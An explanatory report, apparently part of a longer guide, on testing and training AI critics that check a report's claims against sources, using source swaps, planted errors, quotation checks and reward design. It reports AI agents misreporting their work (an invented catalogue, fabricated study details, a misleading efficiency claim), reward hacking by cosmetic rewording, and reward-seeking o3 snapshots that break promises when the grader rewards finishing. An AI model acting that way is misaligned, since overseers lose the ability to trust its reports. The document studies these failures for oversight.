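| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped most when the model had the text it needed to follow them. This fits the weak results from asking for claims "as strongly as the evidence warrants" when the model had only a paragraph. But the experiment tested writers rather than critics, and its score measures only overstatement, so a model could have improved its score by understating its claims. The published example, however, kept its main point and added the conditions under which it held.

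The rule works only if the evidence the critic names bears on the claim, which is another reason to check each finding against its quoted passage. The critic may also not have read the source at all.

Claim (c) is the hardest case, because the critic has no evidence about failure rates or the cost of an outage. Leaving "should order" unchanged would make the recommendation look better founded than it is. Adding "may" wouldn't fix this, because a tentative claim can still lack any basis. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) gives the example of AI explanations of personal sensor data, where "may suggest stress" overreaches if the data contain no sign of stress.

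The reviser can instead state the condition the recommendation depends on. With the earlier break-even figure for a 120-week wait, the sentence would read: "The ministry should order a spare if a missing transformer costs more than €167,000 a week." This is narrower than the original but just as firm, and the official can act on it after finding out the weekly cost.

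## Verifying a claim and rewording it

Requiring a critic to name its evidence helps only if the critic used that evidence, and the revised text doesn't show whether it did. A critic might replace "tripled" with "rose sharply" because it read source 1, or merely because the word looked doubtful.

### A test for verification

A critic has verified a claim against a source only if different information in the source would have led it to a different verdict. Let $V(c, s)$ be the critic's verdict on claim $c$ given source $s$, and let $s'$ be a copy of the source with the opposite information in the passage that bears on $c$. The verdict counts as verification only if

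$$V(c, s) \neq V(c, s').$$

Rewording fails this test, because the critic would make the same edit whatever the source contained. The following table applies the idea to claim (a), with the real figures from source 1 and three invented alternatives:

| Delivery times in source 1, 2021 to 2025 | "Tripled" | "Rose from 50 to 120 weeks" | "Rose sharply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 120 weeks (real) | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
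| 50 to 150 weeks | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| 50 to 100 weeks | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| 50 to 45 weeks | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

A critic can write "rose sharply" without having seen any figures, because the phrase fits three of the four versions, but it can hardly write "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" without having seen them somewhere. "Rose sharply" is true here, but using it removes the only detail that a later reader could have checked against source 1.

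If the critic did open source 1, read both figures and still wrote "rose sharply", then it verified the direction of the change, because it would have written something else if delivery times had fallen. The fault is then in the revision, which leaves out the figures the critic had read. A vaguer sentence is a good repair only when the source is equally vague, for example if source 1 mentioned a sharp rise and gave no figures.

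A critic can reach a correct verdict from memory without verifying the claim against its source. For example, it might remember from its training that waits reached 120 weeks and reject "tripled" without opening source 1. The ministry gets a better report, but the critic would have given the same verdict if the source had been different. The same habit will fail when the critic's memory is out of date or the claim concerns the ministry's own files. A critic can reasonably use its memory to decide which claims to check first, but it shouldn't present what it remembers as a finding about the source.

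A critic with enough background knowledge may also detect that a tester has altered a source. If the altered copy gives 50 and 150 weeks, the critic should report that this source supports "tripled" and separately flag the figures as doubtful.

### Why rewording passes for checking

Graders often see only the finished text. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about two historical texts on heredity and environment. According to the report, the agent had confirmed its results by cataloguing 30 items in one text and 14 in the other. Its code contained no such catalogue, only lists of 10 and 11 features with scores that the agent itself had assigned. The report also presented both texts as coded in full, although the downloads had broken off partway. An AI judge that didn't compare the report with the code gave it full marks on every dimension.

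The tone of a text is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In a session reproduced in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with three invented statements about a study's design, all in the same confident tone. The researcher noticed only because parts of the account were inconsistent. AI reviewers also tend to give cautious text higher marks, so a reviser that adds doubts can score well without checking anything.

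Vaguer claims are also harder to refute, as the table for claim (a) illustrates. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewriting claims affects the models that verify them. Each claim came from a scientific paper and was paired with an original table or figure that supports it and an altered copy that refutes it. A language model rewrote the claims in five ways, from correcting the grammar to making the tone more cautious, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Eleven open-weight models then each judged every claim ten times against the original and ten times against the altered copy. The share of runs that ended in "support" served as the model's probability of support.

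Cautious rewriting made all eleven models more likely to accept a claim, whether the evidence supported or refuted it. The probability of acceptance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points with supporting evidence and by 2 to 9 with refuting evidence. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately", added 1 to 4 points when the evidence refuted the claim. Correcting grammar and improving fluency had little effect. Rewriting a claim to impress reviewers made six of the models less likely to accept it when the evidence supported it.

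Part of this effect is reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is true of more tables than "30%". Four researchers compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and judged that about 18% had changed the meaning. But the effect persisted when Wu and colleagues excluded rewrites that put a cautious word before a number or comparison.

The shifts rarely changed a model's final verdict. Most models gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs, and a shift of a few points doesn't matter when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The shifts could matter for claims a critic is already unsure about, which are also the claims a reviser is most likely to make more cautious. The largest model tested had 38 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about frontier models.

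A whole report can also earn higher scores from an AI judge without any check of its claims. *MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes market reports from Amazon's sales data. One agent queries the database and another writes the report. A reviewer agent then looks at images of the pages and scores them from 1 to 10 for clarity and layout. The writer revises until both scores reach 10 or four rounds have passed. The reviewer never receives the query results, so it can't check whether the report's numbers match the data.

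First drafts scored around 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and the scores rose in later rounds. A reviewer might score a revision higher simply because it is a revision, so Koshkin and colleagues had a model compare versions of 20 reports without telling it which came first. It consistently chose the later ones. People who briefly inspected the reports agreed. The improvement was probably real, since early drafts left out useful findings and contained figures with overlapping text.

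However, some edits didn't make the change the reviewer had requested. When the request was for a larger figure, the writer sometimes saved the figure at a higher resolution instead. The reviewer also sometimes commented on the wrong figure. The writer told the reviewer how it had dealt with each comment, which could make a failed repair look complete. In the ministry's report, a reviser might respond to "source 1 doesn't support this number" by polishing the sentence around the number. An overall preference for the later draft wouldn't reveal that the number was still unsupported. Koshkin and colleagues have tried a separate agent for validating the data, but only in a preliminary analysis.

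### Altering or removing the source

The most direct test gives the critic an altered source and looks for a change in its verdict. The results from Wu, Ho and colleagues show why a tester needs both versions. One small model, InternVL3-2B, answered "support" in 84% of runs with the original evidence and 81% with the altered evidence. Its F1 score of 0.66 looks moderate, but a model that always answered "support" would do slightly better. Half of its "support" verdicts would be right (a precision of 0.5), and it would accept every supported claim (a recall of 1), so

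$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

A stricter score counts a claim only if the model judges it correctly against both versions. InternVL3-2B did this for 4% of the claims, and the best model for only 62%.

A tester can also remove the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models judge claims and name the sentences they had relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". If $a_0$ is the share of correct verdicts with the full document and $a_1$ is the share of the same verdicts that the model still gives after the first deletion, its sensitivity to the evidence is

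$$1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}.$$

The results for a set of claims about Wikipedia articles were:

| Verifier | Accuracy with the full document | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary extra training | 96% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on documents without the evidence | 96% | 99% |

The two specially trained models were almost equally accurate, but one kept nearly nine tenths of its correct verdicts after the sentences it had cited were removed. It may have relied on memory, or it may have kept its verdicts because ordinary training used only claims with sufficient evidence and so never taught it to answer "not enough information". Some documents may also have contained other sentences that supported the same claim.

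Replacing the evidence with its opposite avoids the first of these problems, because the right answer becomes "contradicted". *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes prompts for this, with instructions to invent realistic evidence against a true claim or for a false one. The verifier judges each claim with and without the evidence. The prompt with the evidence includes an instruction to use it together with the verifier's own knowledge. Someone testing whether a critic follows the source should leave out the mention of the model's own knowledge.

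A critic can pass a source-swap test and still be poor at judging whether a source supports a claim. If the tester only changes 120 weeks to 60, a critic that just compares numbers will detect the change. The same critic may miss that the 60% in source 2 applies only to the largest units, so the tester should also alter limiting phrases. A swap also can't reveal what is missing from the source. In Jeffries's archive test, verifiers accepted false answers because the search results were incomplete.

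### Planting errors among sound claims

To test the review of a whole report, an experimenter can falsify some figures and leave the rest alone. Suppose the ministry's report has 100 claims that match their sources, and the experimenter falsifies 20 of them. One critic reads the sources. Another reads nothing and adds a doubt to any sentence that sounds bold. Their results might be as follows:

| | Critic that checks | Critic that rewords |
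|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged or doubted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound claims flagged or doubted | 4 of 80 (5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Share of flags and doubts that fall on false claims | 80% | 20% |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 75 points | 0 points |

The rewording critic doubted sound claims as often as false ones, so choosing 60 sentences at random would have worked equally well. Counting only detections would hide this, because the critic flagged most of the errors. A stricter scorer would count a detection only if the critic gave the correct figure from the source, so "reportedly tripled" would not count. The experimenter should also plant more than 20 errors if possible, because 16 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%.

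Published tests sometimes don't count false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them in 512 comments, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30 in 125 comments. Nobody judged whether the other comments were right, so GPT-5.5 may have found more errors partly because it made more comments.

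Together, the systems found 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used, and no system flagged the omission. A critic of the ministry's report could likewise overlook the missing cost of an outage, even if it caught every wrong number. A test that planted only false figures would not reveal this weakness.

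*ScientistCrew* describes a test that counted both missed errors and false alarms. Its developers planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in a finished paper and ran their AI auditors three times. The auditors found every planted error each time. They raised no false alarms about unchanged citations and two in 57 verdicts on unchanged claims.

Real errors were harder to find. Two people checked five finished papers and found five sentences whose claims went beyond what the studies had tested. The claim auditor caught three of these, but it also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the people had accepted. While one paper was being written, the auditor had passed a sentence about "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. It had matched the sentence to a narrower claim on a list of approved claims. When it later read the paper without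 the list, it flagged the sentence.

The gap was also large in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests checks on answers drawn from databases. When a judge model checked the answers, the system withheld 70% to 90% of those with planted errors but only 44% of the answering model's own wrong answers. It also withheld a third or more of the unchanged, correct answers. A critic's score on planted errors therefore probably overstates how many of a writer's own mistakes the critic would catch.

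Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that were already in the report. In one trial in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model reported six problems in a paper on supply chains, none of them planted, and nobody established whether they were real. An experimenter should therefore begin with claims that people have already checked. A test on a few pages may also be a poor guide to how a critic will handle 75 sources at once, because detection was usable with one to ten documents at a time but collapsed with 48.

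### Comparing the log with the verdicts

A log of the pages a critic opened shows which claims it can't have verified. Suppose the ministry's report cites 60 pages and the critic passes every claim after opening 30 of them. It can't have verified any claim that depends only on the other 30. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more detailed method for agents that write software, which splits an agent's report into checkable claims and compares each one with the record of what the agent did before writing the report.

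The comparison takes little work, but it only catches a critic that skipped its sources. A critic that opened a page may still have answered from memory or received only part of the text, as the agent that wrote about heredity did. The log also has to include any copies the critic received from the writer, or a critic that read every saved copy would appear to have read nothing.

### Requiring a quotation

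A stronger test than a log is to require word-for-word quotations that a program checks, as Hirsch and colleagues also do. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used such quotations to check human reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. The checker could reject a criticism only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper. If the program didn't find the quotation there, it downgraded the verdict. One reviewer had complained that a paper never mentioned earlier work by de Haan and colleagues, and the checker quoted a sentence from the paper that discussed it.

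When a paper lacks something, the checker has no passage to quote as proof. So before it could uphold a complaint that something was missing, it had to list at least three terms it had searched for. The ministry's critic could follow the same rule before reporting that no source gives failure rates for transformers.

Liu and colleagues tested the checker by swapping its source. They turned 25 sentences from a paper into complaints that the paper had omitted those points. The checker judged each complaint against the original paper, where it was false, and against an unrelated paper, where it was true. It got 48 of 50 verdicts right. This is good evidence that its verdicts depended on the paper it was given, though telling two unrelated papers apart is easier than noticing one altered figure.

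In its main use, the checker rejected 18% of the concrete criticisms of 101 papers. Some of those criticisms may have been right when the reviewers made them, because the checker read the final papers and the researchers could have added the missing material after the review. A quotation can therefore be genuine but come from the wrong version. Web pages also change, so a critic should save a copy of each page it quotes.

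A genuine quotation can also leave out the detail being checked. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a financial report in which a deep research agent dated the end of a British competition investigation into Amazon to February 2024. The cited page gives the date as 3 November. A critic could quote "commitments decision published and investigation closed" from that page and still pass the wrong date. The rule should require the quotation to include the figure, date or name being checked.

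A quotation may contain the right number but use it to describe something other than what the claim describes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Claim (b) contains the same kind of error.

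Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a stricter program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. It approved 85 claims, only about a quarter of those it examined, and human annotators judged 78 of the 85 correct. The annotators also found that most of the claims it didn't approve could be traced to the right source. A reviser that expressed doubt about every unapproved claim would therefore weaken more sound claims than faulty ones.

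Mechanical checks can also fail for mundane reasons. In one of *ScientistCrew*'s runs, the program rejected exact quotations because the conversion from PDF had joined letters or left hyphens at line breaks. A program should remove such differences before comparing the text, or the reviser may receive a false alarm about a good source.

### The record a critic should leave

Quotations also help the official check the critic. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifying a report should take far less effort than producing it. The reader should need only the report, its sources and a record of how they connect. A log of the agent's actions isn't enough, because it doesn't link each claim to its evidence.

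The paper gives the example of an AI research system that was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method increased the computation by 23%, but the system still reported better efficiency because accuracy had improved. The evaluators spent hours rereading the code and logs to work out what had happened. A record linking the conclusion to the results would have exposed the conflict much sooner.

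Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit a report. The last column below applies them to the replacement of "tripled" with "rose sharply":

| Measure | Definition | Effect of "rose sharply" |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source | None |
| Provenance soundness | Share of pairs of claim and cited source in which the source supports the claim | Rises |
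| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses | None, but a conflict may become harder to see |
| Audit effort | Average minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim | Probably falls |

Rewording can make a report look easier to audit. If sources support the claims in five of eight pairs, changing "tripled" to "rose sharply" raises soundness from 62.5% to 75% and lets an expert confirm the claim more quickly. Suppose another source gives the 2025 wait as 90 weeks. That figure visibly conflicts with "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" but fits "rose sharply", so the official might never learn that the sources disagree.

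The measures have practical limits. Calculating contradiction transparency requires finding all the conflicts first. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim, but a single difficult inference can take longer to check than ten simple facts. They illustrate the measures with a constructed example, which doesn't show how much time such a record would save in practice.

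The table that links each claim to its source already holds the evidence, the verdict and the repair. If it also keeps the old wording, a reader can apply these measures to both versions of a claim. For an audit, the critic should add three fields, which for claim (a) might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | A saved copy of source 1, with the date on which the critic opened it and the page number of the quoted sentence |
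| Method | Read the passage and divided 120 by 50 |
| Conflicting evidence | None in the sources that the critic opened |

Critics should record how they checked each claim because different errors need different checks. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), a verifier found about 75% of the false claims in Codex's memos by comparing claims with a store of official figures. In memos by Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, it found more than 60% of the false claims by looking up passages in the source text. If a critic's record contains only comparisons of numbers, the official has reason to suspect that the critic neglected the text.

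The record also needs to list the claims that the critic didn't check. Those claims should keep their original wording and be labeled "not checked", since adding "reportedly" would suggest that the critic had found a reason to doubt them. The official can then decide which ones matter enough to investigate.

If a record with the relevant passages cut the time needed to check a citation from five minutes to one, the official could check 75 citations in 75 minutes instead of more than six hours. Faster checking is only useful if the official still notices mistakes. A ministry could test this by planting a few false entries in the record, such as a quotation that omits the disputed figure, and counting how many its officials catch.

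## Training a critic to report real errors

Developers can use planted errors to train a critic as well as to test one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more likely. The wrong reward may produce a critic that invents faults in the ministry's report or only polishes its sentences.

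### What each reward encourages

| Reward for | Advantage | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | A critic that misses "tripled" earns nothing for it | Reporting every suspicion, including invented faults |
| Human approval of the critique | People can judge how serious a fault is | Impressive complaints that the person can't check, or trivial ones that are easy to confirm |
| Improvement of the revised text | The reviser has to be able to use the findings | Cosmetic edits, and credit for changes the reviser would have made anyway |
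| Agreement with a known answer | Style alone earns nothing | Lucky guesses and right verdicts for wrong reasons |

A little arithmetic explains the invented faults. Let a critic earn 1 point for reporting a real error and lose $\lambda$ points for reporting a false one. If a suspicion has probability $p$ of being right, reporting it pays on average when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

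With no penalty for false reports, every suspicion is worth reporting. A penalty of 1 means the critic should be more than 50% confident that an error is real before reporting it, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for reproducing as many human criticisms as possible, with no penalty for writing extra critiques. It wrote far too many, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Its developers switched to a score that also counted precision, but after longer training the model started repeating identical critiques.

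The reward also has to encourage the critic to mark nothing when a text has no errors. *SOPO* (2026) trains a model to mark the unsupported words in a text. The model receives the full reward of 1 if it correctly marks nothing. Otherwise it receives its F1 score, which is zero if it marks anything in a fully supported text.

Training a critic on examples with known answers can still reward faulty reasoning. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that a critique can contain wrong steps and still reach the right judgment. For example, a critic might reject "tripled" because it misread both figures in source 1, and a reward based only on the verdict would reinforce the misreading.

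Some rewards measure only form. One component in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) gives a point when a text's citations exactly match its reference list and deducts one when they don't. The KPMG study could have earned that point with sources that didn't support its claims.

### Whether models state the flaws they detect

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained an early critic on summaries. Human labelers wrote questions about short stories and articles, summaries that answered those questions, and criticisms of summaries. The model learned by imitating these examples, without reinforcement learning. It also learned to judge whether a summary had any flaw and whether a criticism was helpful.

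Labelers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than labelers without help. Some of those flaws could have come from bad criticisms that the labelers accepted too easily, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged a similar share of each group's criticisms valid, 71% and 73%.

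A model might also detect a flaw without stating it. To measure this, the researchers took two answers from the model and chose between them in two ways:

- **Detection:** choose the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Criticism:** have the model criticise both answers, let a person judge how serious each criticism is, and choose the answer with the less serious one.

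If choosing answers by detection works better than choosing them by criticism, the model has information about quality that its criticisms leave out. This happened with summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and for summaries the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. The opposite happened with addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap doesn't prove that the model could identify a flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have recognised a careless labeler's writing style and guessed that the summary was poor. But the difference between detecting a flaw and reporting it still matters for a critic. If a model gives claim (a) a low probability of being right but criticises only its wording, the reviser has no reason to open source 1.

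### CriticGPT and the price of finding more bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT and described each one. They were meant to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
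3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the contractors knew of at least one real fault. Critics were still rewarded for the contractors' approval, but the known bug made it harder to get that approval with an impressive false complaint. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic tests.

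CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, a model without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

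But critiques that made more claims both caught more bugs and contained more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search over 28 possible critiques, picking the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + m \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

In an invented example, a short critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, while a longer one scores 1.6 and criticises five. With $m = 0.1$ the short one wins 2.3 to 2.1, and with $m = 0.3$ the longer one wins 3.1 to 2.9. The developer can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough by changing $m$, without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help human raters most.

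CriticGPT was also tested on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of the flagged answers didn't get a much lower rating.

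### Rewards for checking sources and for useful advice

Several newer methods train critics to judge whether a source supports a text. *FaithLens* (2025) trains a model on pairs of documents and claims, rewarding correct verdicts and good explanations. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model writes unfaithful answers and another learns to detect them. The training data also include faithful answers, so that the detector can't succeed by always objecting. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a small critic to detect when an answer misquotes a table, which is close to the check required for claim (a).

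A critic needs to give advice the reviser can use, as well as a correct verdict. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic found the error in a mathematics answer after its first stage of training, but its advice was so poor that the revised answer was also wrong. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic both for judging correctly and for improving the answer through revision. *ProCrit* (2026), which concerns sarcasm in posts with images, gives the critic +1 when its feedback turns a wrong answer into the right one, −1 when the answer changes to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The −1 discourages feedback that makes correct answers wrong, which a reward for successful repairs alone would not do.

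A research report has no single right answer to compare with. The best-documented method for such texts comes from Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, who trained critics for creative writing and for deep research. The same model, Qwen3-8B, writes the draft and revises it, and a separate copy acts as critic:

1. The writer drafts an answer.
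2. The critic writes four different critiques of that draft.
3. The writer revises the same draft four times, once with each critique.
4. A larger judge model reads the request, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether everything still fits the request.
5. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, which is the reward.
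6. Training makes critiques with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

For a critique with score $r_i$, the strength of the push in step 6 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If the four critiques score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.22, and the values of $A_i$ are about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. All four critiques are of the same draft, so an easy draft gives none of them an advantage.

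The trained critic then helps to train the writer. A judge that doesn't see the critiques picks out revisions that are better than their drafts, and the writer learns to prefer them. In the full version, critic and writer take turns training for three rounds, because a better writer makes different mistakes. On a deep research benchmark, the writer's first answers after training scored as follows:

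| Critic used in training the writer | Key points covered | Key points contradicted | Report quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 1.15% | 81.9 |
| Untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 73.5% | 1.11% | 82.5 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for better revisions | 74.4% | 1.12% | 82.4 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for good-looking critiques | 74.2% | 1.14% | 82.3 |
| 8 billion, rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.2% | 1.09% | 82.6 |
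| The same, trained in turns with the writer | 76.1% | 1.03% | 83.2 |

The small critic trained with TAISCORE did better than a much larger untrained one, but the improvements are modest and clearest for coverage. The share of contradicted points fell by only 0.12 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs. So these critics mainly led the writer to include more of what a good report should contain.

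A control experiment on general writing tasks tested whether critiques improved the revisions. Revising without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points, revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.55, and revising with the matching critique raised it by 2.78. About a third of the improvement would therefore have occurred without a critique, and a reward based only on the revised text would have credited the critic with that third.

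Kim and colleagues checked their judge against Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the same best critique for 89.5% of 200 prompts. This agreement supports the judge's ranking, but the reward doesn't include a check of the cited sources. A critique that led the writer to replace "tripled" with "rose sharply" could earn a high score even if the source says "tripled", because the judge might rate the weakness as real, the revision as responsive and the new sentence as safer. A developer training a citation critic would need to add a reward for correctly judging whether sources support the claims that cite them.

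### Missed faults and unjustified criticism

A developer who knows only that a critic often fails can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty $\lambda$. The penalty may be too high if the critic misses faults, and is probably too low if it makes baseless complaints. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two failures separately. A review has a major omission if it misses a serious fault or ends with one unresolved, and a major overcritique if it contains a serious allegation that it should drop or narrow.

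Their system, EquiReview-R, reviews scientific papers. It is a procedure for existing models and involves no new training, but it addresses the same trade-off. It begins with a list of criticisms from another AI reviewer, E3. In an earlier collection of such reviews, 96.3% of the criticisms had never been confirmed, narrowed or rejected. EquiReview-R deals with those before it looks for more:

1. For each criticism, it records the alleged fault, the passage concerned, the strongest evidence on each side, and what would settle the matter.
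2. It keeps, narrows, merges or removes the criticism accordingly. A serious criticism that it can't settle has to stay visible.
3. It searches for missing faults twice, once without looking at the existing review and once looking for topics the review neglects.
4. It stops, continues, or defers to a person if it lacks material or expertise.

On 271 papers that the researchers hadn't used during development, the results were:

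| Reviewer | Model calls per paper | Papers with a major omission | Papers with a major overcritique | Criticisms shown per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with extra computation | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

E3 used the extra computation to write more criticisms, and its overcritique didn't improve. EquiReview-R used about the same amount to check criticisms and roughly halved the overcritique. The experiment shows that EquiReview-R didn't miss meaningfully more faults than E3, but it doesn't show that EquiReview-R missed fewer. When the researchers removed the checking stage, overcritique rose to 14.2%, so that stage probably explains most of the reduction.

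In a separate test, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of planted faults and raised false concerns about 3.3% of clean texts. E3 with extra computation found 96.7% but raised false concerns about 10.8%. Missing slightly more faults in exchange for far fewer false concerns is a good tradeoff for a critic of strategic reports, because each baseless objection wastes the official's time or damages a sound claim.

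All the judges were versions of GPT-5.6, so they may share errors. They agreed much less about whether a fault was serious (0.52) than about whether it was real (0.74). Zhang and colleagues say that experts and models from other families should repeat the evaluation before anyone deploys the system. They also released 1,900 review records that show how each criticism changed and on what evidence. A developer could use these to train a critic to withdraw its own bad objections.

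### Why rewarding the look of a report is risky

The easiest reward to build for a critic is an AI judge's score for the revised report. But AI judges tend to prefer cautious text, as shown in the experiments on rewritten scientific paragraphs. A critic could therefore raise its reward by suggesting changing "tripled" to "reportedly tripled" without opening source 1.

A capable model may go further and work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while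 OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any of the documents, so the notable change is that it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied.

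None of these models was a critic, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment identifies a problem that developers wouldn't notice just by seeing that reports looked better. Højmark and colleagues warn that under a flawed grader, a reward-seeking model "pursues what looks correct over what is correct". A reward-seeking critic might read the sources carefully when it expected somebody to check its work but only reword claims otherwise, so it would pass the developer's tests but fail when the ministry used it.

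Overall scores can also rise while factual support falls. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model rewarded only for correct final answers improved from 3.42 to 3.65 on a combined quality score. Its correctness, relevance and consistency rose, but its factual support fell by 0.43 points. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

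The source-swap test suggests a safer reward for a citation critic. The developer could present each claim twice, once with the real source and once with an altered copy, and reward the critic only if both verdicts are right. A critic that always approved the claim, or always raised a doubt, would get no reward, so even a critic that optimized only for its grade would have to read the source.

### Whether critics help people judge reports

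A critic's purpose in oversight is to let people judge work they couldn't check alone. It can fail at this even if it is usually right, because people may accept its mistakes along with its correct findings.

The OpenAI experiments are encouraging. Saunders and colleagues' labelers found more of the deliberate flaws with a critic model's help. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and often deleted comments they disagreed with. These contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than contractors working without it.

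In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied a task closer to the ministry's. They had people and an AI fact-checker from Google DeepMind judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

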